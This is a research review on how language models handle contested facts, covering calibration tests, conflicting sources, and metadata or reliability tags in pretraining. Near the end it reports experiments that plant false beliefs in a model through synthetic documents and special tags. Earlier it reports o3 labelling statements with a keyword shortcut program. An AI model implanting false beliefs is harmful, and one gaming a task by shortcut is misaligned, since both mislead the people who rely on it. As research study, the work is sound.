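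For English, the best single cutoff was 108 documents. Predicting that the model would recall every fact above the cutoff and none below it was right 82% of the time. That is only slightly better than predicting it would recall every fact, because it recalled about 80% of them. The cutoff of 108 is a rough guide to the scale, not a minimum. The best cutoffs for other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, partly because a model can sometimes recall a rare fact in one language after learning it in English.

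Larger models need fewer examples to learn a fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) checked more than 8,900 scholarly references produced by 38 models. In a group of 16 models from four families, model size and how common the topic was in training text together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy, and 74% to 94% within single families. Timing may also matter. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that it kept learning and forgetting facts, so frequency alone didn't determine which facts it retained at the end.

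Kalai and colleagues give a lower limit on errors for very rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a training corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others don't appear at all, and a model can't work out a missing birthday from a pattern.

Frédéric Chopin's disputed birthday presumably appears in thousands of documents, so a model has a good chance of learning both dates and roughly how common each one is. If only ten documents mention Maren's birthplace, seven giving Riga and three giving Tartu, a model may learn neither town and spread its guesses over Riga, Tallinn and Berlin. Its uncertainty would be appropriate, but it would come from having seen too little about her, and a user couldn't tell from its answers that two sources disagree.

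## How models handle contested topics now

A chatbot asked where Ilse Maren was born might answer "Riga", "Riga or Tartu", or "I don't know". Expected calibration error can't score any of these answers without an answer key, so researchers have to compare them with something else.

### What to measure without an answer key

There are at least three candidates:

| Standard | Example of a good result | What it can miss |
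|---|---|---|
| Experts' stated confidence | Climate scientists attach "medium confidence" to a statement, and the model picks the same level | The experts may be too sure or not sure enough |
| The spread of informed views | 60% of specialists think Maren was born in Riga, and the model answers Riga about 60% of the time | A majority of specialists can be wrong |
| Acknowledgement of the disagreement | The model reports that the parish register gives Riga and the memoir Tartu | The model may mention both towns but lean heavily towards the wrong one |

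A model can do well on one standard and badly on another. For example, if archivists were almost certain that the register is right, an answer that treated the two towns as equally likely would acknowledge the disagreement but greatly understate their confidence in the register.

Published tests exist for the first and third standards. No study appears to have tested the second by comparing the spread of a model's answers with a survey of specialists. The closest substitute measures how evenly a model uses the conflicting documents it is given.

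### A test built from reverted words

*DYNAMICQA* is the closest existing test of whether Wikipedia's edit history can predict a model's uncertainty. Its disputable questions come from words that editors swapped and then swapped back:

1. Take the articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.
2. Find each edit that the next edit exactly undid.
3. Keep the pair if the only difference is one word in place of another.
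4. Discard it if either editor was anonymous, since the edit may be vandalism.
5. Discard it if a program rates the two words as nearly identical in meaning (a similarity above 0.98).
6. Have a language model write a question that the word answers, and drop any question that contains its own answer.
7. Have people check what is left.

Two people checked each question, and a third settled their disagreements. They could accept a question, rewrite it, discard it or mark it as misinformation. One question they removed asked which country's agency manages the Chernobyl exclusion zone, with "china" and "ukraine" as the rival answers. The checkers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this relatively low. Even with the text in front of them, people often disagreed about whether a revert reflected a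 real dispute.

This left 694 questions, each with two possible answers. Some aren't factual disputes, because the rules allowed pairs such as "Danish" and "Scandinavian", which can both be true. Maren's birthplace would have passed most of the filters, but her article isn't on the list of controversial issues, so the program would never have checked it.

For comparison, the researchers used 2,500 static facts that nobody had edited in Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, and 2,495 changing facts with more than one edit. They tested the chat versions of three models with about seven billion parameters each. Each model answered every question ten times, and a program grouped the answers by meaning to calculate semantic entropy. These are the averages when the models saw only the question:

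| Kind of fact | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Changing | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Disputable | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 |

Llama-2 and Mistral were 7% to 8% more uncertain about disputable facts than about static ones, while Qwen2 showed no difference. Pham and colleagues cite the dataset as evidence that models are more uncertain about disputable facts, but that is true of only two of these three models.

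### Why a gap in entropy isn't calibration

Even a large gap would show only that a model treats two groups of questions differently. To call the model calibrated, the researchers would need to know how uncertain it should be about each disputed fact, and the dataset doesn't include that. Llama-2 might be much too confident about both groups and still show a gap of 1.3.

The static facts are also a poor baseline for the disputable questions. Without help, the models answered only 9% to 13% of them correctly, so most of their uncertainty there probably came from ignorance. The comparison therefore confuses uncertainty about obscure facts with uncertainty about disputed ones. A better baseline would be settled facts from the same controversial articles.

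The scale causes a further problem. If a model's ten answers fall into V groups with different meanings, and p(g) is the probability the model gives to the answers in group g, the formula is:

SE ≈ −(1/V) × Σ ln p(g)

Suppose a model gives Riga a probability of 70% and Tartu 30%. The score is −(ln 0.7 + ln 0.3)/2, or 0.78. If one of the ten answers is something else, with a probability of 0.1%, the score rises to about 2.8, although the probabilities of Riga and Tartu have hardly changed. The formula counts a rare answer as heavily as a common one. It also gives higher scores to longer answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If controversial subjects drew longer answers, that alone could explain a gap of 7% or 8%.

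The researchers also measured each model's loss on an answer they planned to supply, given only the question. The loss was higher for disputable facts than for static ones, and the difference was far too large to be chance. They take this to mean that disputed facts are harder to update. But the high loss doesn't fit well with the idea that the models had learned both sides, because a model that gave Riga 70% and Tartu 30% would have a fairly low loss on either town. The models may have learned neither answer well, or the disputed words may have been rarer.

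Finally, the researchers gave each model a passage that contained one particular answer:

| Model | Switched to the passage's answer: static | Switched: disputable | Kept a different answer: static | Kept: disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 63.8% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 62.5% | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 59.5% | 6.9% | 7.4% |

All three models resisted the passage somewhat more often when the fact was disputable. The differences are clear for Llama-2 and small for Qwen2.

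Edit histories look more promising as a signal for changing facts. In Llama-2, semantic entropy, which measures the spread of the model's own answers, had almost no correlation with how far a passage shifted those answers (0.003), while the number of Wikidata edits had a correlation of −0.27. The edit count was therefore the better guide to the model's behaviour, but still a weak one, and these edits mostly record facts that changed. The obvious next step would be to use the revert counts for the 694 disputable questions to test whether questions with more reverts produce more uncertainty.

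Nobody appears to have repeated the disputable part of the test on newer models. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) is a reproducibility study of the dataset, but it concerns facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the write-up of a keynote talk, restates the original findings and calls for better measures of conflict inside a model. The three models originally tested are several generations old, and the researchers expected weaker effects in larger models.

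### Climate statements with graded confidence

Climate science has a public record of how sure experts are, which the reverted words lack. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its report authors to end many statements with a confidence level, which reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used 8,094 such statements, with 300 in the test set. They hid the label and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence.

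| Who chose the label | Share matching the experts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| A small model trained on the other 7,794 statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% |
| Three people with degrees but no climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% |

Without a search, the best chatbot got about half the labels right. Nearly all the models tended to pick confidence levels that were too high, especially for statements the experts had rated low or medium, where a model most needs to express doubt.

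Some of the successes may have little to do with climate science. When the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 to label all 300 statements, it wrote a short program that looked for certain words and chose high confidence for "very likely", medium for "suggest" and low for "unlikely". The program matched the experts 40.7% of the time, better than the three people and close to GPT-4o. The wording of these statements evidently reveals a good deal about their labels, but a sentence such as "Ilse Maren was born in Riga" has no such clues.

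A model that searched for an IPCC statement may have found the answer, because the IPCC's reports are public and print the confidence label right after each statement. That would still be useful to someone asking about the climate. The search result shows that a model can report experts' confidence when they have published it, but not that the model could judge the evidence if they hadn't.

Longer reasoning didn't help. Lacombe and colleagues varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to think before it answered:

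| Thinking tokens | Labels matching the experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| Best result, between 64 and 192 | 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 (the maximum) | 41.7% |

With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the early gain may be luck. The overconfidence is more worrying. The model's average confidence was 6% above the experts' with no thinking tokens and 21.3% above with 384. The excess also grew, from 15.6% to 35.6%, on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has graded by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning harms calibration, but they varied its length in only one model, which is now well out of date.

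This test also measures something narrower than calibration in ordinary use, because the model only has to guess which label experts chose for a finished sentence. It might do that well and still sound completely certain when a user asks about the same subject. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest testing free-form answers next.

### How far one document can move an answer

Settling disputes at answer time depends on models weighing search results. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how supplied arguments change a model's position on 107 debated issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They rewrote the questions in neutral language and told the model to choose one of two positions. Five models answered questions on all the issues, and four more answered questions on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

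The researchers first asked each question 90 times without providing any arguments. The share of answers on each side could be compared with a survey of informed people, although the study didn't do so. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. All five models strongly agreed with one another on 21 issues, including whether golf is a sport and whether employers should require vaccination. Unless informed people are nearly unanimous about these issues, a model that matched the spread of their views would vary its answers more.

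The researchers then added arguments written by people. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers had been evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. With only arguments for removal, all of its answers favored removal, and with only arguments against, 97.2% opposed it. Llama 3.1 405B's answers about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, were always negative when it was given only criticism of the law. Adding a single argument in the law's favor reduced the share of negative answers to 6.7%.

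A model should shift its answer somewhat in response to evidence, but people have argued about the Affordable Care Act for more than 15 years, so one more short argument should barely change a well-informed view. If a search returns three critical pages and no favorable ones, the user will get a very different answer from someone whose search also found a favorable page. The instruction to choose a side makes these swings look larger than they would in an ordinary conversation, where a model can describe both positions.

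Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose a side, for example 83.3% of the time on gun control. These refusals disappeared once the prompt included any arguments, even an equal number for each side. Because the refusals depended on the form of the request, they are not good evidence that the model had identified the question as contested.

### Copies that outweigh better sources

In Maren's case, the model should also take each document's source into account. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's profession. It attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attributions changed the model's choice.

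Most of the models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers gave them one table from a government and two copies of a conflicting table, both attributed to the same social media user, all 13 models favored the social media version.

Two further variations show what the models were responding to:

| What supported the social media version | Average change in the models' preference |
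|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |

Repeating the text had nearly the same effect with or without a second witness, while adding a second witness without repeating the text had little effect. A search that returned ten copies of a Wikipedia article naming Riga and one scan of Maren's memoir would probably push these models towards Riga.

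Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repeated text. This training, combined with a credibility instruction, cut the effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the model's original preference for better sources.

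They also tried adding "Can't be answered" as a third choice, which was arguably correct because nothing in the tables showed which answer was right. Most models rarely chose it. Without source names, the average probability they gave it ranged from 0.2% for two of the OLMo models to 59.4% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The facts were fictional and the models couldn't reason step by step, so these figures may overstate the problem for a modern chatbot.

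Reasoning seems to help models apply their judgments about sources. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction, with instructions to ignore unreliable ones. When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model copied the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. Yet all of them could correctly identify the better sources when asked. Reasoning models had a much smaller gap between how they rated sources and how they used them.

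When two documents disagreed, the test marked an answer as wrong if it gave both versions. That makes sense when an encyclopedia contradicts fan fiction, but when a register contradicts a memoir, the best answer gives both versions, and the test would mark it wrong. A developer who trained a model to do well on tests like this might therefore make it worse at handling real disputes.

### Whether answers admit the disagreement

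*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures acknowledgement directly. The method splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against every document the model received. It then calculates two scores, both of which are better when lower. The first is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second divides the number of documents that contradict a claim by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages the result over the claims.

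Suppose a model receives the register and the memoir, and answers that Maren was a sculptor born in Riga. Both documents support "sculptor", but they disagree about the birthplace. One of the two claims is in conflict, so the first score is 0.5. The second is (0 + 0.5)/2, or 0.25. If the model instead writes that sources give either Riga or Tartu, each document supports part of the claim, so both scores are zero.

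Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports on 100 subjects, using documents that contradicted one another. They varied only the instructions:

| Model | No advice about conflict | Told to hedge | Given detailed rules on hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

About half the claims in these reports took one side of a disagreement in the documents, and telling the models to be careful hardly changed that. The scoring may be partly responsible. If a report says one source gives Riga and another gives Tartu, the program may split the sentence into two claims and count each as one-sided. The researchers suspect this is why detailed rules sometimes made the score worse. The three models are also smaller than developers' current flagship models.

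Specific information worked better than general advice. In another experiment, models used ten web pages to answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions. The researchers then told each model which of its claims conflicted with the pages and let it answer again. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked it to pay attention to the evidence. Three other models gained less, between about 1 and 2.5 points.

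The feedback could also lead a model to a wrong answer. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the program reported a conflict, the model changed its answer because more of the pages described chewing as illegal.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, look at how evenly a model uses conflicting documents. Their dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 examples of six kinds of conflict. For three of these kinds, the model has to find a correct answer. The best of seven models did so 68.0% of the time for outdated information, 61.5% for misinformation and only 44.3% for faulty reasoning.

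The other three kinds have no single right answer, and the model has to write a balanced summary. To score it, the researchers estimate each document's contribution by calculating how much more probable the summary becomes when they add that document, averaged over all combinations of the others. They then convert each document's share of the total contribution into a score from 0, for equal use, to 100, for a summary that relies on one document. With two documents, the score is the difference between their shares, so 70% for the register and 30% for the memoir would give 40.

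On conflicts between perspectives, the seven models scored from 29.8 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 36.9 (GPT-5). All seven relied too heavily on whichever document came first. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of opposing perspectives, 35% of the content came from the first document, compared with an even share of about 22%. When several people or things shared a name, the first document supplied 69%, about twice an even share. The birthplace a summary gives for Maren could therefore depend on which page the search engine ranked first.

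A simple program could usually detect from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B whether the model's documents contradicted one another. When the researchers adjusted that activity to reduce the first document's influence, the model's score for perspectives improved from 36.9 to 27.7 (lower is better).

Using documents equally can also create false balance. A summary that drew equally on a chemist and on someone who denies that acid rain exists would get a perfect score for balance. The measure works only if the documents deserve equal weight, and deciding whether they do is the hard part of most real disputes.

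### A fixed rule or a prior

Many systems for handling conflicts follow one fixed rule, such as always trusting the documents over what the model learned in training. Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule can work everywhere. They give a right answer one point, a wrong answer minus one, and no answer zero, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%.

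Now let π be the share of cases in which the documents are right. The average score of a fixed rule is:

S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents)

Under a fixed rule, a system's expected score changes linearly with π, the share of its documents that are right. For example, a system that trusts its documents might score 70 out of 100 when they are right and −65 when they are wrong. It would average 56.5 if 90% of them were right, but −24.5 if only 30% were, in which case it would do better to say nothing. A system that knew π could switch between rules and would never do worse than the best fixed one.

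Pham and Tran asked models the same questions with correct, missing, wrong and competing information. With one Qwen model, methods that followed the documents scored between 64 and 72 when the documents were correct and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Wrong documents often led the models to abandon correct answers. Of the questions this Qwen model could answer correctly by itself, it got only 8.2% right after being given a wrong document, even though it was allowed to use its own knowledge.

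Their own system first asks the model to write down what it knows, estimates how reliable each note is, and then applies a user-set value of π. When π matched the true share of correct documents, the system beat the best alternative at every mixture they tried, by up to 26 points. It didn't help when the model didn't already know the answer.

Some methods measure how much a document changes the model's prediction and give the document more weight when the change is large. Pham and Tran showed that the size of this change reveals a conflict but not which side is right. When the document was wrong, the measure averaged 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't. A bare "contested" flag has the same limitation. It could lower a model's confidence in Riga, but working out by how much would require other information, such as the register's record on other birthplaces.

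The approach is harder to apply to contested claims because estimating π requires checking past answers against the truth. The scoring also fits them poorly. If Riga and Tartu are equally likely, the model gains nothing by answering, but a reader would gain a lot from an answer that gave both towns and explained the evidence.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Companies that build chatbots have mostly approached contested topics as a question of political fairness. Anthropic has reported a measure of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and in November 2025 it described an automated version. The test gives a model pairs of requests on the same subject from opposing political sides, and a second model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful and engaged. Fortune (2025) lists the results:

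| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much, especially since the scores depend on which model does the grading. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge for a sample of 250 prompts. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

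Even a perfect score would show only that a model treats the two sides alike. A model could write equally good essays for Riga and for Tartu whether it gave Riga a probability of 50% or 99%. On a question with a factual answer, such as whether acid rain damages lakes, a well-calibrated model should tell both sides the same thing, which one side may find less helpful. Equal treatment is a more sensible goal for disputes over values.

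OpenAI has its own test for signs of bias in realistic conversations with ChatGPT. Axios reports that GPT-5 showed less bias on it than any of the company's earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, the test leaves out answers that use web search, because finding and choosing sources involves separate systems. The test therefore doesn't cover how ChatGPT responds when the pages it finds disagree.

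## Whether flags in training data could teach doubt

In Liu, Halfaker and colleagues' tests, telling models to hedge barely changed how often they took one side of a dispute. A developer might therefore try to teach doubt earlier, while the model is still learning the facts. If a program flags the sentence "Ilse Maren was born in Riga" because of the edit war over her birthplace, the developer still has to decide what to do with the flag before the sentence enters the training text.

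### Six ways to use a flag

| Form | What goes into training | What the model would have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tag before the document | "Contested article", then Maren's biography | To rely less on claims from tagged documents |
| Tag beside the claim | "Ilse Maren was born in Riga (disputed)." | To connect the doubt with the birthplace and nothing else |
| Rewritten claim | "The parish register gives Ilse Maren's birthplace as Riga, her memoir as Tartu." | The disagreement, as an ordinary fact |
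| Both versions | Six copies that name Riga and four that name Tartu | To match the chosen proportions |
| Lower weight | The original sentence, counting a tenth as much in the loss | Less about her birthplace |
| Flag kept for later | The original sentence, with the flag in a separate list | Nothing yet; example answers teach it later to give both towns |

A tag before the document leaves the sentence unchanged. The next word after "Ilse Maren was born in" is still "Riga", so the model does best by giving Riga a probability of almost 100% whenever it sees the tag. The tag can help only indirectly, if the model learns that tagged documents often conflict with other text and relies on them less.

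The position of a tag beside the claim matters. If "disputed" comes after "Riga", the model predicts the birthplace before it reaches the tag. It would learn to name Riga as confidently as before and then add "disputed". That answer could still be useful, but the model might also start adding the word after every birthplace.

Rewriting gives the model both towns and the reason for the disagreement, but the rewritten text has to represent the evidence accurately. If a false alarm led a program to change "Species evolve" to "Some sources hold that species evolve", the false balance would be in the text itself and would almost certainly affect what the model learns. The rewritten sentence may also be outweighed by forty websites that still name only Riga.

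Those forty websites are also a problem for mixing versions. To bring Riga's share down to 60%, the developer would need about 27 documents that name Tartu, and a program that removes near-duplicates might delete most of them. Someone would also first have to justify choosing 60%.

Lowering the weight of disputed text doesn't necessarily create any doubt between the two answers. Suppose n(R) documents name Riga and n(T) name Tartu, and each counts w(R) or w(T) times in the loss. A model that matches the weighted frequencies gives Riga a probability of:

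q = w(R) × n(R) / (w(R) × n(R) + w(T) × n(T))

With 70 documents for Riga and 30 for Tartu, q is 70%. If every document counts a tenth as much, q is still 70%, although the model may learn neither town well. If only the Riga documents count a tenth as much, q falls to 19%, which favors Tartu for no good reason. Lower weights seem better suited to vandalism, where the developer wants the model to learn less.

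The developer could keep the flags for later and leave the pretraining text unchanged. Some flagged claims could then be used to write example answers for chat training, and the rest reserved for testing. This assumes the model already knows both towns or can find them in a search. Otherwise, it may only learn to write "sources disagree" about subjects that sound controversial.

These are predictions from how training works. Most of the related experiments put labels in front of whole documents.

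### What labels do in pretraining

Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents with information about them added to the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo, which puts the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain text so that the model will also work without these labels. MeCo excludes the labels from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them.

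They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and tested them on ten sets of questions, without labels:

| Label during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Website name | 56.7 |
| Scrambled website name | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Ending of the website name only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Website name, with no plain text at the end | 50.3 |

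A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to score 56.7, which MeCo matched with 33% less data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences mean little.

A scrambled name, such as a random string that always stands for Wikipedia, worked as well as the real name, even though it only shows which documents come from the same place. A "contested" flag might therefore help a model sort its training text without teaching it anything about doubt. Ending training on plain text also matters, because a model that always trains with labels does badly without them.

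A yes-or-no flag sorts documents much more coarsely than website names do. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that only full web addresses sped up training, while quality scores on a short scale and broad topic labels gave no clear benefit. The addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 with five worked examples before each question, but only to 46.9 without examples. Combining addresses with quality scores was worse than using no labels. The researchers also tried MeCo and found no gain, possibly because their data and tests were different.

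In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tried finer labels and also tried putting labels after the text. Without labels, the average score was 46.7.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
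| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

A model trained with detailed quality scores needed 40% fewer tokens to match the final performance of a model trained without labels, while three-level scores didn't help when they came first. A developer might do better with a graded flag, such as one based on the number of recent mutual reverts, than with a simple "contested" label.

Labels after the text work differently because the model has to predict them. A flag there could teach a model to recognise contested passages from their content. But the model with two-digit scores after the text learned to predict them very accurately without gaining much elsewhere, so learning to recognise disputes might not change a model's confidence in either side.

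Even uninformative labels can have an effect. Adding the same five new tokens to every document raised the average to 47.1. A test of contested flags therefore has to include meaningless flags for comparison.

Labels are also practical in larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports placing labels for content type, language, domain and source before each text during pretraining.

### Short questions

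A user who asks "Where was Ilse Maren born?" gives the model little context. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with artificial languages. They made 32 grammars by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. A label could reveal the choices at one, three or all five levels, and half the training sequences had no label.

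The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sequence, without a label, and counted how often it finished the sequence grammatically:

| Levels revealed in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models that had trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on the shortest prompts. With longer prompts they caught up, and some did better than the unlabelled model. The explanation starts from this formula:

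P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, label) × P(label | question)

The sum covers every possible label. Training with labels helps a model learn what to write for a given label, but gives it less practice at working out the label from the text.

Suppose a model has learned to give Riga a probability of 50% in contested text and 95% elsewhere. If it estimates from Maren's name alone that there is a 20% chance the text is contested, it will give Riga 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95%, or 86%. Most of the doubt has disappeared, even though the model learned what the developer intended.

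A contested-or-not flag is closest to the one-level label, which did almost no harm on short prompts. The experiment therefore gives more reason to avoid detailed flags than simple ones. Detailed labels worked better in *Beyond URLs*, but the two results may be compatible, because labels for real documents are easier to guess from a few words than the rules of an artificial grammar.

Nearly all of these results concern training speed and task scores. Higuchi and colleagues also measured expected calibration error and found no significant difference between models trained with and without labels. But they measured it over all the symbols in an artificial language, where nothing is disputed. Overall error can also hide opposite mistakes on contested and settled claims.

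### Learning which source to rely on

A contested flag has to change how much a model relies on a statement, which is harder than sorting documents. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a label can do this, mainly with a model of 2.8 billion parameters:

1. They gave famous people random nicknames and wrote definitions such as "xyz Cleopatra". A meaningless string of letters came before each definition. One string served as the reliable tag and another as the unreliable tag.
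2. They trained the model on the definitions together with questions and answers about the nicknames. The answers always agreed with definitions under the reliable tag and always contradicted those under the unreliable one.
3. They continued training on definitions of new nicknames, without questions and answers. A third of the definitions had the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag and a third a tag that the model hadn't seen before. All of these definitions were correct.
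4. They asked questions about the new nicknames without showing a tag.

The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models. This is the best evidence that a label can affect what a model learns even when the question doesn't include the label.

Even when the tags were correct for only 95% of the people, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. When the tags were correct only half the time, they made no difference. So if most edit-history flags were right, a mistaken flag on evolution could outweigh some of the text that supports evolution.

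The effect also depended on details that a developer might not control:

- On the most direct questions, such as what name a nickname stood for, the person's name had to come last in the definition. A flag might therefore work for "Ilse Maren was born in Riga" and fail for "Riga was the birthplace of Ilse Maren".
- The effect weakened when the model processed more examples between updates, although its general performance fell as well. Pretraining usually processes millions of tokens between updates.
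- The unfamiliar tag sometimes worked better than the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the result went away when they trained on everything together.

The experiments used only artificial data and counted correct answers, without measuring confidence. They also included a simple program trained to identify, from the model's internal activity while it answered, which tag a definition had carried. In the standard set-up, the program failed. The model may therefore just learn unreliable claims less well. It probably doesn't recall that a claim was unreliable and discount it when answering.

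For Maren, that could produce the wrong kind of doubt. The model would be unsure because it had barely learned "Riga", not because it had learned that her memoir names Tartu.

*Taken out of context* (2023) tested a similar idea with named sources. GPT-3 trained on conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, it also saw text that agreed with one outlet without naming it. The researchers then asked about the remaining 20:

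| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model followed TechNews on new chatbots |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

A model gets the most answers right by always choosing the better source, so 92% isn't a mistake. But a calibrated model should also give that answer a probability of only about 75%, and the experiment recorded just which answer the model chose.

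*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later explained this kind of result as an inference in which the model uses facts from earlier training to work out which source best explains its current input. If that is right, a flag for contested claims would need other training text that shows what the flag means.

### When the question has no flag

Warnings that aren't connected to other evidence seem much weaker. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on artificial documents that presented false claims as true, usually 40,000 for each claim. Some claims were plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

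In one test, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had made it up to mislead language models. Another version also listed the false statements. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the plausible ones. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that the documents were false.

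Maren's birth in Riga is plausible, so a "contested" tag before her biography would probably do little by itself. The comparison isn't exact, because 40,000 documents about one fact is far more than the training text would contain about her. The notices also came during later training, but a developer could use flags throughout pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues also tried adding a short tag to the false documents, excluding the tag from the loss, and mixing in ordinary web pages. The model then brought up the false fact less often in unrelated conversations, but still largely believed it. A contested flag might similarly make a model mention Riga less often while leaving it just as confident when someone asks.

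Instructions worked better in example conversations than before documents. When the conversations included an instruction to pretend that a false fact was true, the model stopped treating the fact as true once the instruction was removed. This gives some support to keeping flags for later training, although pretending that a claim is true is different from being unsure about it.

Slocum's result may differ from Krasheninnikov's because of the other text in the training data. Krasheninnikov's data included many claims that were tagged as unreliable and contradicted other training text. Slocum's documents carried notices describing them as false, but the training data had no similar examples to teach the model how to use those notices.

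This is a problem for flags on Wikipedia articles because many websites copy Wikipedia. If forty copies repeat that Maren was born in Riga, the flagged sentence agrees with almost all the other training text about her. Across many articles, the model could learn that flagged claims are well supported. To prevent this, a developer would need to include enough text that contradicts flagged claims, perhaps the rejected versions from the articles' edit histories.

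A learned tag can strongly affect how a model treats the text inside it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts inside a special tag. The researchers measured how strongly a model's internal activity suggested words about falsehood. False statements inside the tag scored 1.46 before training and close to zero afterwards. The score for false statements outside the tag also fell, though by less. A contested tag might also affect text outside it, making the model doubt nearby claims that nobody disputes.

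Models also respond inconsistently to explicit reliability figures in a prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), answers moved towards a hint even when the prompt described the hint's source as right 0% of the time. A source described as 1% reliable had more influence than one described as 5% reliable. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. As the stated reliability of a misleading source rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma followed it rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4's rate changed little. A "60% likely" flag may therefore not produce 60% confidence unless training teaches the model what the number means.

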